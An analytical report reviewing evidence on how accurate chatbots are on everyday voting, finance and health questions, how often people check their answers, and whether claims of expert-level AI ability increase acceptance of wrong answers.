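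Chen and colleagues found that people's views of AI were partly corrected even when they saw no totals. Among people who had seen the "tool" video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated the mental abilities of language models at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for those who hadn't yet. For the "companion" video, the ratings were 5.4 and 5.8. The other groups showed no clear change. The contradictions in Theta's paragraphs probably caused the lower ratings, since they were the only errors most participants could see. Readers would be less likely to notice last year's income limit in a fluent sentence, because nothing in the sentence contradicts it.

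When users miss most of a chatbot's errors, experience can raise an expectation that was already too high. Suppose a user has heard that a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and she gives this claim as much weight as 20 answers she has checked herself, 19 right and one wrong. The chatbot is actually right 85% of the time on the facts she asks about. If she discovered every mistake, then after 100 questions she would have counted 104 right answers out of 120, and her estimate would fall to 87%. If she discovered only one mistake in ten, she would notice one or two of the 15, and her estimate would rise to about 98%, above the advertised figure. She would also believe she had tested the chatbot herself.

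### The missing experiment

Sorted by what changed, the experiments leave an obvious gap.

| Experiment | What people heard | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Felten and colleagues | An ordinary mouse has AI support | Expectations | Performance, ratings after use |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | A chatbot is caring, manipulative or neither | Ratings of trust and the conversation itself | Acceptance of wrong answers not measured |
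| Landrum and colleagues | Advice comes from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | Nothing clear | Credibility, willingness to recommend the advice |
| Vorobeva and colleagues | A company promotes its AI | Willingness to deal with the AI fell | Acceptance of wrong answers not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | AI described in human or technical terms | Little or nothing | Opinions about AI |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models are machines, tools or companions | Some ratings, and agreement with contradictory answers | Overall agreement |
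| Yin and colleagues | A model's accuracy on the same task | Ratings of trust, and agreement by about five points | Little effect left after a poor record |

None of these researchers showed people a real claim of expert-level performance and then counted how many wrong answers to everyday questions they accepted, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Anyone arguing that capability claims cause over-reliance, or that they hardly matter, therefore has to combine results from different experiments.

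Counting accepted errors takes more people than the 400 or so per group that would be enough to compare estimates of accuracy. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers without having heard any claim, and 65% after hearing one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.60)²

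which comes to about 1,470 if each person judges one wrong answer. Judging several reduces the number, but not in proportion, because a person who accepts one wrong answer is likely to accept the next. With two wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.3 between them, about 950 people per group would do. On the same assumption, groups of 150 who judge four wrong answers each, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, can reliably reveal a difference of about nine points but not one of five.

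A five-point effect would be worth finding, even though no single user would notice it. If a chatbot gets one everyday answer in ten wrong, the effect would add one accepted mistake in every 200 questions. If each of the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health in a week asked one such question after hearing the claim, that would be 1.5 million extra accepted mistakes.

The experiment could extend the test of human projection sketched earlier. One group reads a real but very broad claim, such as Altman's "PhD-level" line. Another reads a real but narrow one, such as GPT-6 Astra's score of 49 out of 50 on physics research problems. A control group again reads an unrelated technology story. Everyone then helps a fictional person answer ten questions about deadlines, tax limits and doses. They see answers that look like an ordinary chatbot's, two of which contain mistakes that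 real chatbots have made. Participants can accept an answer or open the official page, and they learn the right answers before they leave.

Payment should encourage checking only among people who judge the chatbot's accuracy correctly. If a right answer earns 50 cents and opening the official page costs 5 cents, checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. The chance here is 20%, so participants who estimate it correctly will check every answer. If the claim convinces participants that the chance is only 5%, they won't check, and they will lose 50 cents on each of the chatbot's two mistakes.

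The main result would be the share of wrong answers that each group accepts without opening the page. The researchers should also record how often people check right answers, since a claim that ended needless checking would have a benefit. If only the broad claim raises acceptance of errors, the problem is phrases like "any topic", which companies could easily drop. If the narrow claim has the same effect, people are generalizing from physics to deadlines on their own, and more careful wording would help less.

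If no group differs from the others, the result would be hard to interpret, because everyone may have heard such claims for years before taking part. The researchers could ask about this beforehand and look separately at people who rarely follow AI news. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, failures on easy tasks also put these people off most. Detecting a true effect of two points, about the size that the carry-over between tasks suggests, would require more than 9,000 people per group if each made one judgement. That is a large sample for a university laboratory, though not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

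The researchers should invite all participants back a week later to answer a few more questions, and let them choose between the chatbot and a search engine. Most people hear these claims days or months before they need to look up a deadline, and a claim whose effect has faded by then can't do much harm. Letting participants choose would also show whether a claim brings new people to chatbots.

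## How accurate chatbots are on everyday questions

Researchers who tested chatbots on everyday questions in 2026 reported failure rates from 0% to 90%. Much of that range comes from which products they tested, whether the rules had changed recently, and what they counted as a failure. On voting rules, the better chatbots now give a wrong or outdated answer about one time in ten, and the worst about one time in three. Chatbots do worse on personal finance, at least when answers are marked strictly.

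### Why a model that solves research problems can miss a date

A chatbot can't work out a registration deadline by reasoning alone, because officials set the date and may have changed it last month. It needs to have learned the current rule in training or to find it on the web. The answer to a physics problem, by contrast, follows from known laws and will be the same next year.

Chatbots often give voters outdated rules. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the research organization Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models voters' questions. Minnesota used to require the witness on an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024 any adult US citizen can sign, but the models frequently gave the old requirement, which could send a voter looking for a notary she doesn't need. In Arizona, voters whose signatures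 officials can't match have five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the earlier rule, which allowed five business days. After a Tuesday election, the deadline is now Sunday, but under the old rule it was the following Tuesday. A voter who checked one chatbot's answer with another could easily have gotten the same wrong deadline from both.

Chatbots also sometimes get rules wrong when those rules vary by place. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found in its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several chatbots presented rules from one UK nation as if they applied across the UK. In the US, de la Fuente and colleagues found answers suggesting that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Some states restrict this, and breaking the rules can be a crime.

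Many questions leave out a detail that the answer depends on. When the British consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT, "Do I need travel insurance?", the chatbot said insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries that share a visa policy. Insurance isn't legally required for people travelling without a visa, and UK residents don't need a visa. A travel agent would probably have asked which passport the customer held before answering.

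Chatbots may also leave out details that a voter doesn't know to ask about. Utah requires four digits of identification on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked specifically about the digits, 10 of 12 answers explained this. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 explained what happens without them.

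Web search helps chatbots with outdated knowledge, but their answers then depend on the pages they find. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with incorrect information, which AI also seemed to have helped write. ChatGPT's guide for an address in Missouri included a US Senate race that didn't exist. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, tested six chatbots on the news and found that they relied heavily on English-language pages even for news in other languages. Those pages may give different figures.

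Chatbots sometimes answer without searching the web. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of answers that cited no sources were accurate and complete, compared with 63% of all answers in English and Spanish. But searching isn't enough, because the chatbot also has to find the right page and apply it to the right voter. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 4.6 model searched the web for 95% of the midterm questions in the company's own test. The same model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions, though these were probably harder.

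Finally, the person asking may be using a weaker model than the one in the news. When the financial technology company Saturn tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it classed as free, the model explained a pension tax rule incorrectly. Following its answer could have led to a £17,500 tax bill, according to *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that relays a Financial Times report.

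### Voting questions

The largest of these tests, which NPR reported before the midterms, had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Gardner (2026) describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, written for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit she founded. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions to test what people actually type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the flawed ones, the mistake could make someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

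Accuracy varied more by product than by question. On voting, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven products gave the same number of answers, the error rate for the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) must have averaged about 7%.

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, according to McQue. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

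Anthropic's objection has some merit. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a banner in the ordinary Claude product that sends people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. The banner appears outside the answer, so a test of the answers alone misses it. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong date, and someone who already has a plausible date may see no reason to click.

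Someone preparing to vote usually has several questions, for example about registration, identification, mail ballots, polling hours and the final day to return a ballot. If each answer has a 14% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.14)⁵ = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53

or 53%. The chance of at least one answer that could cause a missed deadline or a similar problem is lower, about 26%. The choice of chatbot changes the result a lot:

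| Chance that one answer is wrong | Chance of at least one wrong answer in five |
|---|---|
| 7% (the average estimated for the other four products) | 30% |
| 10% (ChatGPT) | 41% |
| 14% (all seven products) | 53% |
| 25% (Copilot) | 76% |
| 33% (Claude) | 87% |

The 14% figure gives each product equal weight, but ChatGPT has far more users than Claude or Copilot, so 41% is probably closer to the typical risk. Mistakes also aren't fully independent, because a chatbot that finds last year's page for a state may get several answers wrong at once. This leaves more users with no mistakes and some with many.

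De la Fuente and colleagues tested fewer answers but marked them in more detail. In June 2026 they asked 15 questions about each of ten states in English and Spanish, using each developer's default free model with web search on. They first wrote full reference answers from official sources. They counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or be turned away.

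In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 89% fully right and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models, from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, got between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 questions in English, so chance could explain the gap between the top two, but not their lead over the rest. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, mainly because the answers left more out.

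These results probably make chatbots look worse than they are nationally on average, because the researchers chose states partly for having changed or disputed rules. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, so voters using the ordinary apps may get different answers. Their 12% is close to Gardner's 13.9%, although the two teams used different questions and tested in different months.

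In the British test, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. It scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were reliable on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated rules as current, and in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent. Asking again can expose an error when a chatbot's answers vary, but it helps much less with a mistake like the Arizona deadline, which appeared in answer after answer.

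### What counts as a wrong answer

States United, a US group that works on elections, found no factual errors when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers in January and February 2026. It asked simpler questions, such as when the primary is and how to register, and covered only three states. Partway through, Google replaced many of its written answers with lists of links, which contain few facts to get wrong. These lists made up at least 79 of the 402 responses. With no errors in the remaining 323, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

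The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time." The share with at least one factual error was much lower.

| Test of election questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
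|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | A mistake that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete information | 29% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
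| Forum AI, published May 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

In all three tests with two rows, the stricter definition more than doubles the failure rate for the same answers. For someone with a deadline, the best definition probably counts only mistakes and omissions that could spoil their plans, such as a missing registration step, and ignores errors like a wrong founding date for the election office.

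Results also depend on whether a study counts claims or answers. Research at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited sources. A study for the New York Times, cited by States United, found problems of this kind in 37% to 56% of answers. The two findings may be compatible. If 1 claim in 9 lacks support, 38% of answers with four claims and 56% of answers with seven will contain at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim can still be true, so neither study gives the share of wrong answers.

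### Money questions

The most discouraging figures come from *Artificial Authority* (2026), in which the company Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. The average pass rate was 43% after Saturn excluded a retired model, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, passed 61% of the time.

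Saturn failed any answer that lacked a single required figure, rule, warning or deadline. By Randall's figures, incomplete answers and missing figures or deadlines account for 55.5% of the failures, invented rules for 6.1% and outdated rules for 2.3%. If each failed answer belongs to just one category, about 32 of every 100 answers failed for leaving something out, and about 5 for using an invented or outdated rule. Forgiving every omission would raise the average pass rate to about 75%. It is therefore misleading to say that chatbots give false financial information 57% of the time, although forgiving every omission would be too generous, because leaving out a deadline can cost as much as getting it wrong.

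Some of the false information could cost users money. 金融界 reports that in one answer, a model invented a rule that borrowers could stop repaying their student loans by moving abroad. Randall notes that the wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones.

Saturn also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms and gains if people conclude that they need an adviser, or that AI needs a specialist company's support. This doesn't make the results false, and its report is not hostile to AI in general. But Saturn wrote the questions and decided what a complete answer must contain, so an independent test with separate scores for errors and omissions would be more convincing.

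Many of Saturn's questions are also broader than the simplest high-stakes everyday questions. An answer about how to draw a pension, for example, may need several rules, a warning and two deadlines, whereas the yearly Isa allowance is one number. Saturn's average is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot gets one tax limit wrong.

### Health questions

The best experiment on what happens when the public uses a chatbot's answers is in health, although it tested older models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

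| | Correctly identified a condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people who used their own sources. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, since they identified a condition 94.9% of the time on their own. Bean and colleagues attribute the problem to the interaction between people and the models, and found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted it. A company could truthfully advertise the 94.9% even if users still got wrong answers.

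The experiment is less informative about short factual questions. Someone who asks for the largest safe daily dose of a named painkiller has much less to explain than someone with unfamiliar symptoms. But the person asking about the painkiller might forget to mention liver disease, or might also be taking a cold remedy that contains the same drug, and the limit for a healthy adult would then be too high.

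Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may ask better questions. OpenAI's comparison with physicians is encouraging about the quality of a free model's answers, but it didn't test what users did with those answers. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with today's free chatbots would show whether better answers lead to better decisions. Adding questions about doses and drug combinations would make the experiment more relevant to everyday facts.

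### Whether difficulty predicts mistakes

In Saturn's data, how hard a question seems to people predicts fairly well whether models will get it wrong. This is evidence against a jagged capability profile, at least within one subject. Models passed 54% of the easiest questions, which required general financial knowledge and no calculation, and 12% of the hard ones, which combined several tax rules and exact figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99% of the hard questions.

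Some of that gap may come from Saturn's marking rules, which would give long questions lower pass rates even if every item were equally difficult. If a model gets each required item right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 53% of questions that require six items and 12% of questions that require twenty. These figures almost match Saturn's, though real items surely differ in difficulty.

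Within finance, there is therefore some basis for expecting a chatbot that succeeds on hard questions to do better on easy ones. For example, someone who sees a chatbot work out a complicated inheritance tax bill is right to expect it to do better on a simple question about savings. But it would be a mistake to expect it to be almost always right, because even the easiest questions had a pass rate of only 54%.

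In the test of voting questions by de la Fuente and colleagues, the four questions with the most errors mostly concerned rules that had changed or that depended on the voter's circumstances. One was whether Pennsylvania officials would notify voters who made a mistake on a mail ballot. In at least one language, all six models wrongly answered that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could disqualify the ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter can't tell from such a question that its answer has changed. Meta's model also got a very simple question wrong, twice giving the wrong date for Election Day.

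The contrast is greater across subjects. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of 50 research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, passed 33% of Saturn's hard finance questions. Most people would find the physics far harder. But the physics graders looked for one correct final answer, while Saturn required answers to satisfy every item, so the two scores can't measure how uneven the models' abilities are. They do show that success at research physics doesn't guarantee a complete answer about a pension.

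Average scores can also hide occasional very bad answers. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British government services and found "extremely high variance and a 'long tail'" in all of them, meaning that they usually did reasonably well but sometimes went badly wrong. Giving the models example answers to imitate made their own answers shorter and less accurate, because the models drew more on information that the government website didn't support.

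### Free and paid models

Paid models do better than free ones, at least on financial questions. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%, according to Randall. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82% of the time. The best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna on its maximum setting, failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for the best paid model. People who can't afford an adviser are also the most likely to use a free model, so they may get the weakest answers.

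But the choice of product can matter more than whether it is free. The six default models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested differed by 28 percentage points in English, twice the average gap between free and paid models in Saturn's test. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that in ODI's tests, smaller models often did about as well as large, closed ones such as ChatGPT. Someone with a voting question might therefore get a more accurate answer from a good free chatbot than from a weaker paid one.

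Users can't easily tell which chatbot is better. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models in the voting test, but government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, and Gemini cited about three times as many sources. Counting the links under an answer would not have helped a voter choose between chatbots.

Rankings also change from test to test. When Which? compared AI tools on consumer questions, Perplexity scored highest and ChatGPT second lowest. ChatGPT did much better in the 2026 voting tests. A chatbot's reputation from last year's shopping and travel questions may be a poor guide to whether this year's model gets a county's voter registration deadline right.

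### Search engines, helplines and professionals

Comparisons with search give some support to the view that people rely on chatbots too little. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

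The scoring was lenient toward the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link passed even though a reader might have clicked on a bad one. The chatbots' advantage may therefore be larger than the gap in failure rates, at least for this kind of question.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than either the chatbots or the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing mostly did not. People who think they are using a search engine may therefore be relying on AI that is less accurate than a chatbot. Google disputed the method and said the questions were rare.

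In a second comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied people looking up political issues around the country's 2024 general election. Their knowledge increased about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. Bean and colleagues also found no clear difference between chatbots and people's usual sources. All three comparisons suggest that chatbots are about as good as ordinary search or better, although none covers deadlines or tax limits. For those, a search engine often puts the official page near the top, so a chatbot has less room to improve on it.

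Official pages are an awkward baseline because researchers take the correct answers from them. A person who found the right page and understood it completely would therefore score close to 100% in these tests. Neither de la Fuente and colleagues nor States United asked voters to try this, so their tests don't show how many would succeed. Official sites can also contain old pages and outdated documents, and de la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to look for them.

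Neither team asked election office helplines its questions either. A clerk knows the local rules and can ask where the caller lives, but the office may be closed when someone calls. A fair comparison would give callers and chatbot users the same situation to ask about, and count unanswered calls as well as wrong answers.

For questions about money, the ideal alternative to a chatbot is a professional adviser, but only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice, according to 金融界. Without a chatbot, most of the rest would ask a relative, search the web or do nothing. Saturn's test doesn't show whether a chatbot that passes 43% of the test's questions is worse than any of these options. Saturn also didn't report how human advisers would score if they had to mention every required item from memory.

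Sarah Coles, head of personal finance at the investment company AJ Bell, told the Financial Times that some advisers were hearing from clients who wanted to know whether odd suggestions from AI had already done damage. She thinks that people who need real support should see a professional, but that AI can still help with budgeting and basic research.

### Change over time

Chatbots have become more accurate on basic election facts. In autumn 2025, States United found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's, and a few months later it found none. The group changed its questions and dropped three of the six states between rounds, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Many of the correct answers were still incomplete. ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election site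 in only 39.4% of its responses.

Sources have probably improved as well. AI Democracy Projects (2024) described the election answers it tested as "plausible-sounding unverified guesses". By June 2026, 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voting questions from de la Fuente and colleagues led to government pages and 25% to civic nonprofits. In English, the models also refuted false or misleading claims about elections 91% of the time and affirmed them about 1% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones in Saturn's test too.

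Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests. Whether their everyday answers improve as fast as their research mathematics depends on what caused the mistakes. In Ohio, the most accurate model answered 83% of de la Fuente and colleagues' questions fully correctly and the least accurate answered 30%, so a better model helps there. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% right, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. The researchers suspect current information about Arizona's rules was hard to find. A more capable model might search for longer or notice that two pages conflict, but the most direct remedy is for officials to publish the new deadline clearly and take down the old one.

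## How people use chatbots for facts and how often they check

A chatbot that gives an outdated deadline harms only people who ask about the deadline and act on the answer. About two in five US adults use chatbots to search for information, and about a third use them for health. How many check the answers is much less certain. Some people check nearly every answer and others check almost none, and how often they check seems to depend more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer.

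### What people ask about

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they "ever use" an AI chatbot. Of all adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, with 44% using it. Only 6% used Claude, so its high error rate on voting questions probably misled far fewer voters than the same rate in ChatGPT would have. People who don't use chatbots may still get answers from AI, because 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

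One purpose on Pew's list, "to search for information", could mean looking up an actor's age or a drug dose. The list also had no item for money or law, so it can't show how many people ask chatbots about tax limits or tenants' rights. British financial advisers have heard from clients worried about odd suggestions from AI, so some people do ask about money.

There are many more figures on health. Pew Research Center covered the subject in two further surveys, reported in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* and *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The health research organization KFF (2026) ran two more.

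| Survey | US adults asked | What they said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | 5,111 | Got health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | Ever used chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, May 2026 | 2,480 | Used AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
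| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488 | Used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. The eight reasons in the June survey included understanding lab results and learning more about a doctor's diagnosis. Someone who has a chatbot explain a blood test, or a parent who looks up a dose of fever medicine, may not call that "medical advice". Use has also grown. KFF reports that the monthly figure was 17% two years earlier.

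Estimates for the 2026 elections vary even more. In mid-October, 8% of 5,273 US adults told Pew that they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, most commonly to learn candidates' positions or check facts (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026)). The same month, 21% said in an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. That figure includes plans, and "AI" can also mean search summaries, so the two results may be compatible. In an online survey of 1,892 people in May, 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

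None of the three questions specifically covers looking up how and when to vote, the use that matters most for someone's right to vote. A voter who asked ChatGPT only for the registration deadline could truthfully have said no to the questions about candidates. She might have said yes to Pew's broader question, but its 8% figure doesn't show how many people did what she did.

Usage logs don't depend on what people remember or how they understand a survey question. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that about one in four ChatGPT queries sought information. That figure includes a great deal of trivia. It may also leave out many everyday high-stakes questions, because the analysis has separate categories for practical guidance and technical help. A question about how to claim a tax credit, for example, could fall under practical guidance.

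### Using what they say they distrust

Polls often seem to show that people rely on chatbots they don't trust. In the summer of 2026, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults about 15 sources of information on the government. Chatbots came last for trust, with only 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit, but 11% got information about the government from them every day.

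The people who used chatbots for this purpose at least once a week could all have trusted them at least moderately. Only 22% used them that often, while 29% had at least moderate trust, including 22% who trusted them a moderate amount. People were also getting information from sources they doubted long before chatbots existed, and the gap between use and high trust is much wider for social media, which 42% used daily and 12% trusted highly.

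Ratings from users are better evidence. Among people who get health information from chatbots, 48% told Pew Research Center that the information was highly convenient, but only 18% said it was highly accurate. At least 30% therefore found it highly convenient but did not rate it highly accurate. Only 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Most users were in between, and it can be sensible to use a fairly accurate source because it is quick.

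KFF asked people why they used AI for health. Wanting quick information or support was a major reason for 65%, while 18% said a major reason was that the information seemed as reliable as a health care provider's. This suggests that convenience matters more than claims of expertise. But reliability was at least a minor reason for 65%, so belief in the AI's competence does play some part. People also don't always know their own reasons, and someone may find a chatbot convenient partly because she believes she won't have to check it.

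Interviews with eight graduate students show that people can distrust AI and still use it heavily. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found that students trusted teaching staff more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. One student, who called AI terrible at maths, said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a parent with a feverish child at midnight is in much the same position.

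Distrust also keeps some people from using chatbots at all. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. That is about 23% of all US adults, and some of them would probably get better answers from a good chatbot than from their current sources. Even more non-users, 60%, gave a lack of interest as a major reason.

KFF reports that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. People who trust AI may be more likely to try it, or trying it may increase their trust. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but interviewing the same people before and after they start using a chatbot could.

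### Who checks

In an AP-NORC poll, only 20% of US adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% were not confident that they could tell what is true from what is false in chatbots' answers. People may not check even when they know they should.

In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. This is only a rough measure of how often people check a chatbot's answers. Some of the other 42% may not have needed a doctor, for example if they had asked about a mild cold. Those who did see one may have gone for treatment without mentioning the chatbot's answer.

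In a trivia experiment, Yazan and colleagues observed people's behavior directly, using a browser extension to record which pages the 199 participants opened. Of these, 82 opened an outside website that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. The remaining 54, about a quarter, checked only some answers.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside website. Participants were about as likely to check a correct answer as a wrong one, so those who checked only some answers weren't managing to pick out the wrong ones. Only about 1% of the outside pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links.

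Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were also more likely to look elsewhere and much less likely to agree with its answer. Capability claims most plausibly affect checking by changing this judgment. Someone who has read that an AI solves physics problems is less likely to think that a question about trivia or a tax limit is too hard for it. But participants rated the difficulty after giving their answers, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

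People who opened more ordinary websites did not get more answers right, but people who tended to consult other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to verify answers. The evidence for that advice is weak, because the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who consult several tools may just be better at finding things out. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's mistake, as with Arizona's deadline for fixing ballot signatures.

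The choice of questions explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. One was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and even Wikipedia had a misleading answer. By contrast, someone who needs a registration deadline can settle it by checking the official page. Trivia experiments can therefore make checking look less useful than it is for everyday facts. They may also make people look more careless, because little is at stake.

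The sample was also unusual. About 52% of participants used chatbots every day, compared with 24% of US adults in Pew's February survey. Participants were paid volunteers from an online research platform, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the researchers could see the pages they visited, which may have encouraged them to check. Yazan and colleagues also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is a reasonable way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it also excludes anyone who normally accepts every answer at once. The share of people who never check is probably higher in daily life than in this experiment.

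### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin looked for signs of checking in conversations that people had for their own purposes. They used an AI model to sort users' replies to 368,644 checkable answers. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer or offered a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection.

The study counts an exchange only if the user wrote back, so the 29% figure isn't the share of all answers that people check. If someone asks for a registration deadline and doesn't reply to the answer, the study leaves out the exchange, whether they copied the date unchecked or checked it on the official site. The conversations are better evidence of how people argue with chatbots than of how they look up single facts.

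The conversations support the finding that some people question chatbot answers far more than others. Among conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least about 71% of answers. These sceptical conversations were more common when the first message asked for information or technical help than when it asked for help with writing.

The chatbots often made checking harder by citing sources without linking to them. About 32% of their answers appeared to cite research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. A citation without a link can reassure users without giving them a page to check. Biswas and Lin's method sometimes mistook other phrases for appeals to authority, so they estimate that the real ratio of such appeals to web addresses is about 16 to 1. Some links may also have been lost when the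 conversations were saved. The records end in 2025, and the chatbots tested on voting questions in June 2026 cited government pages far more often.

### When people accept wrong answers

Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested how often people notice that a chatbot's reasoning is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer, along with a chatbot they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when its answer was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove this pattern.

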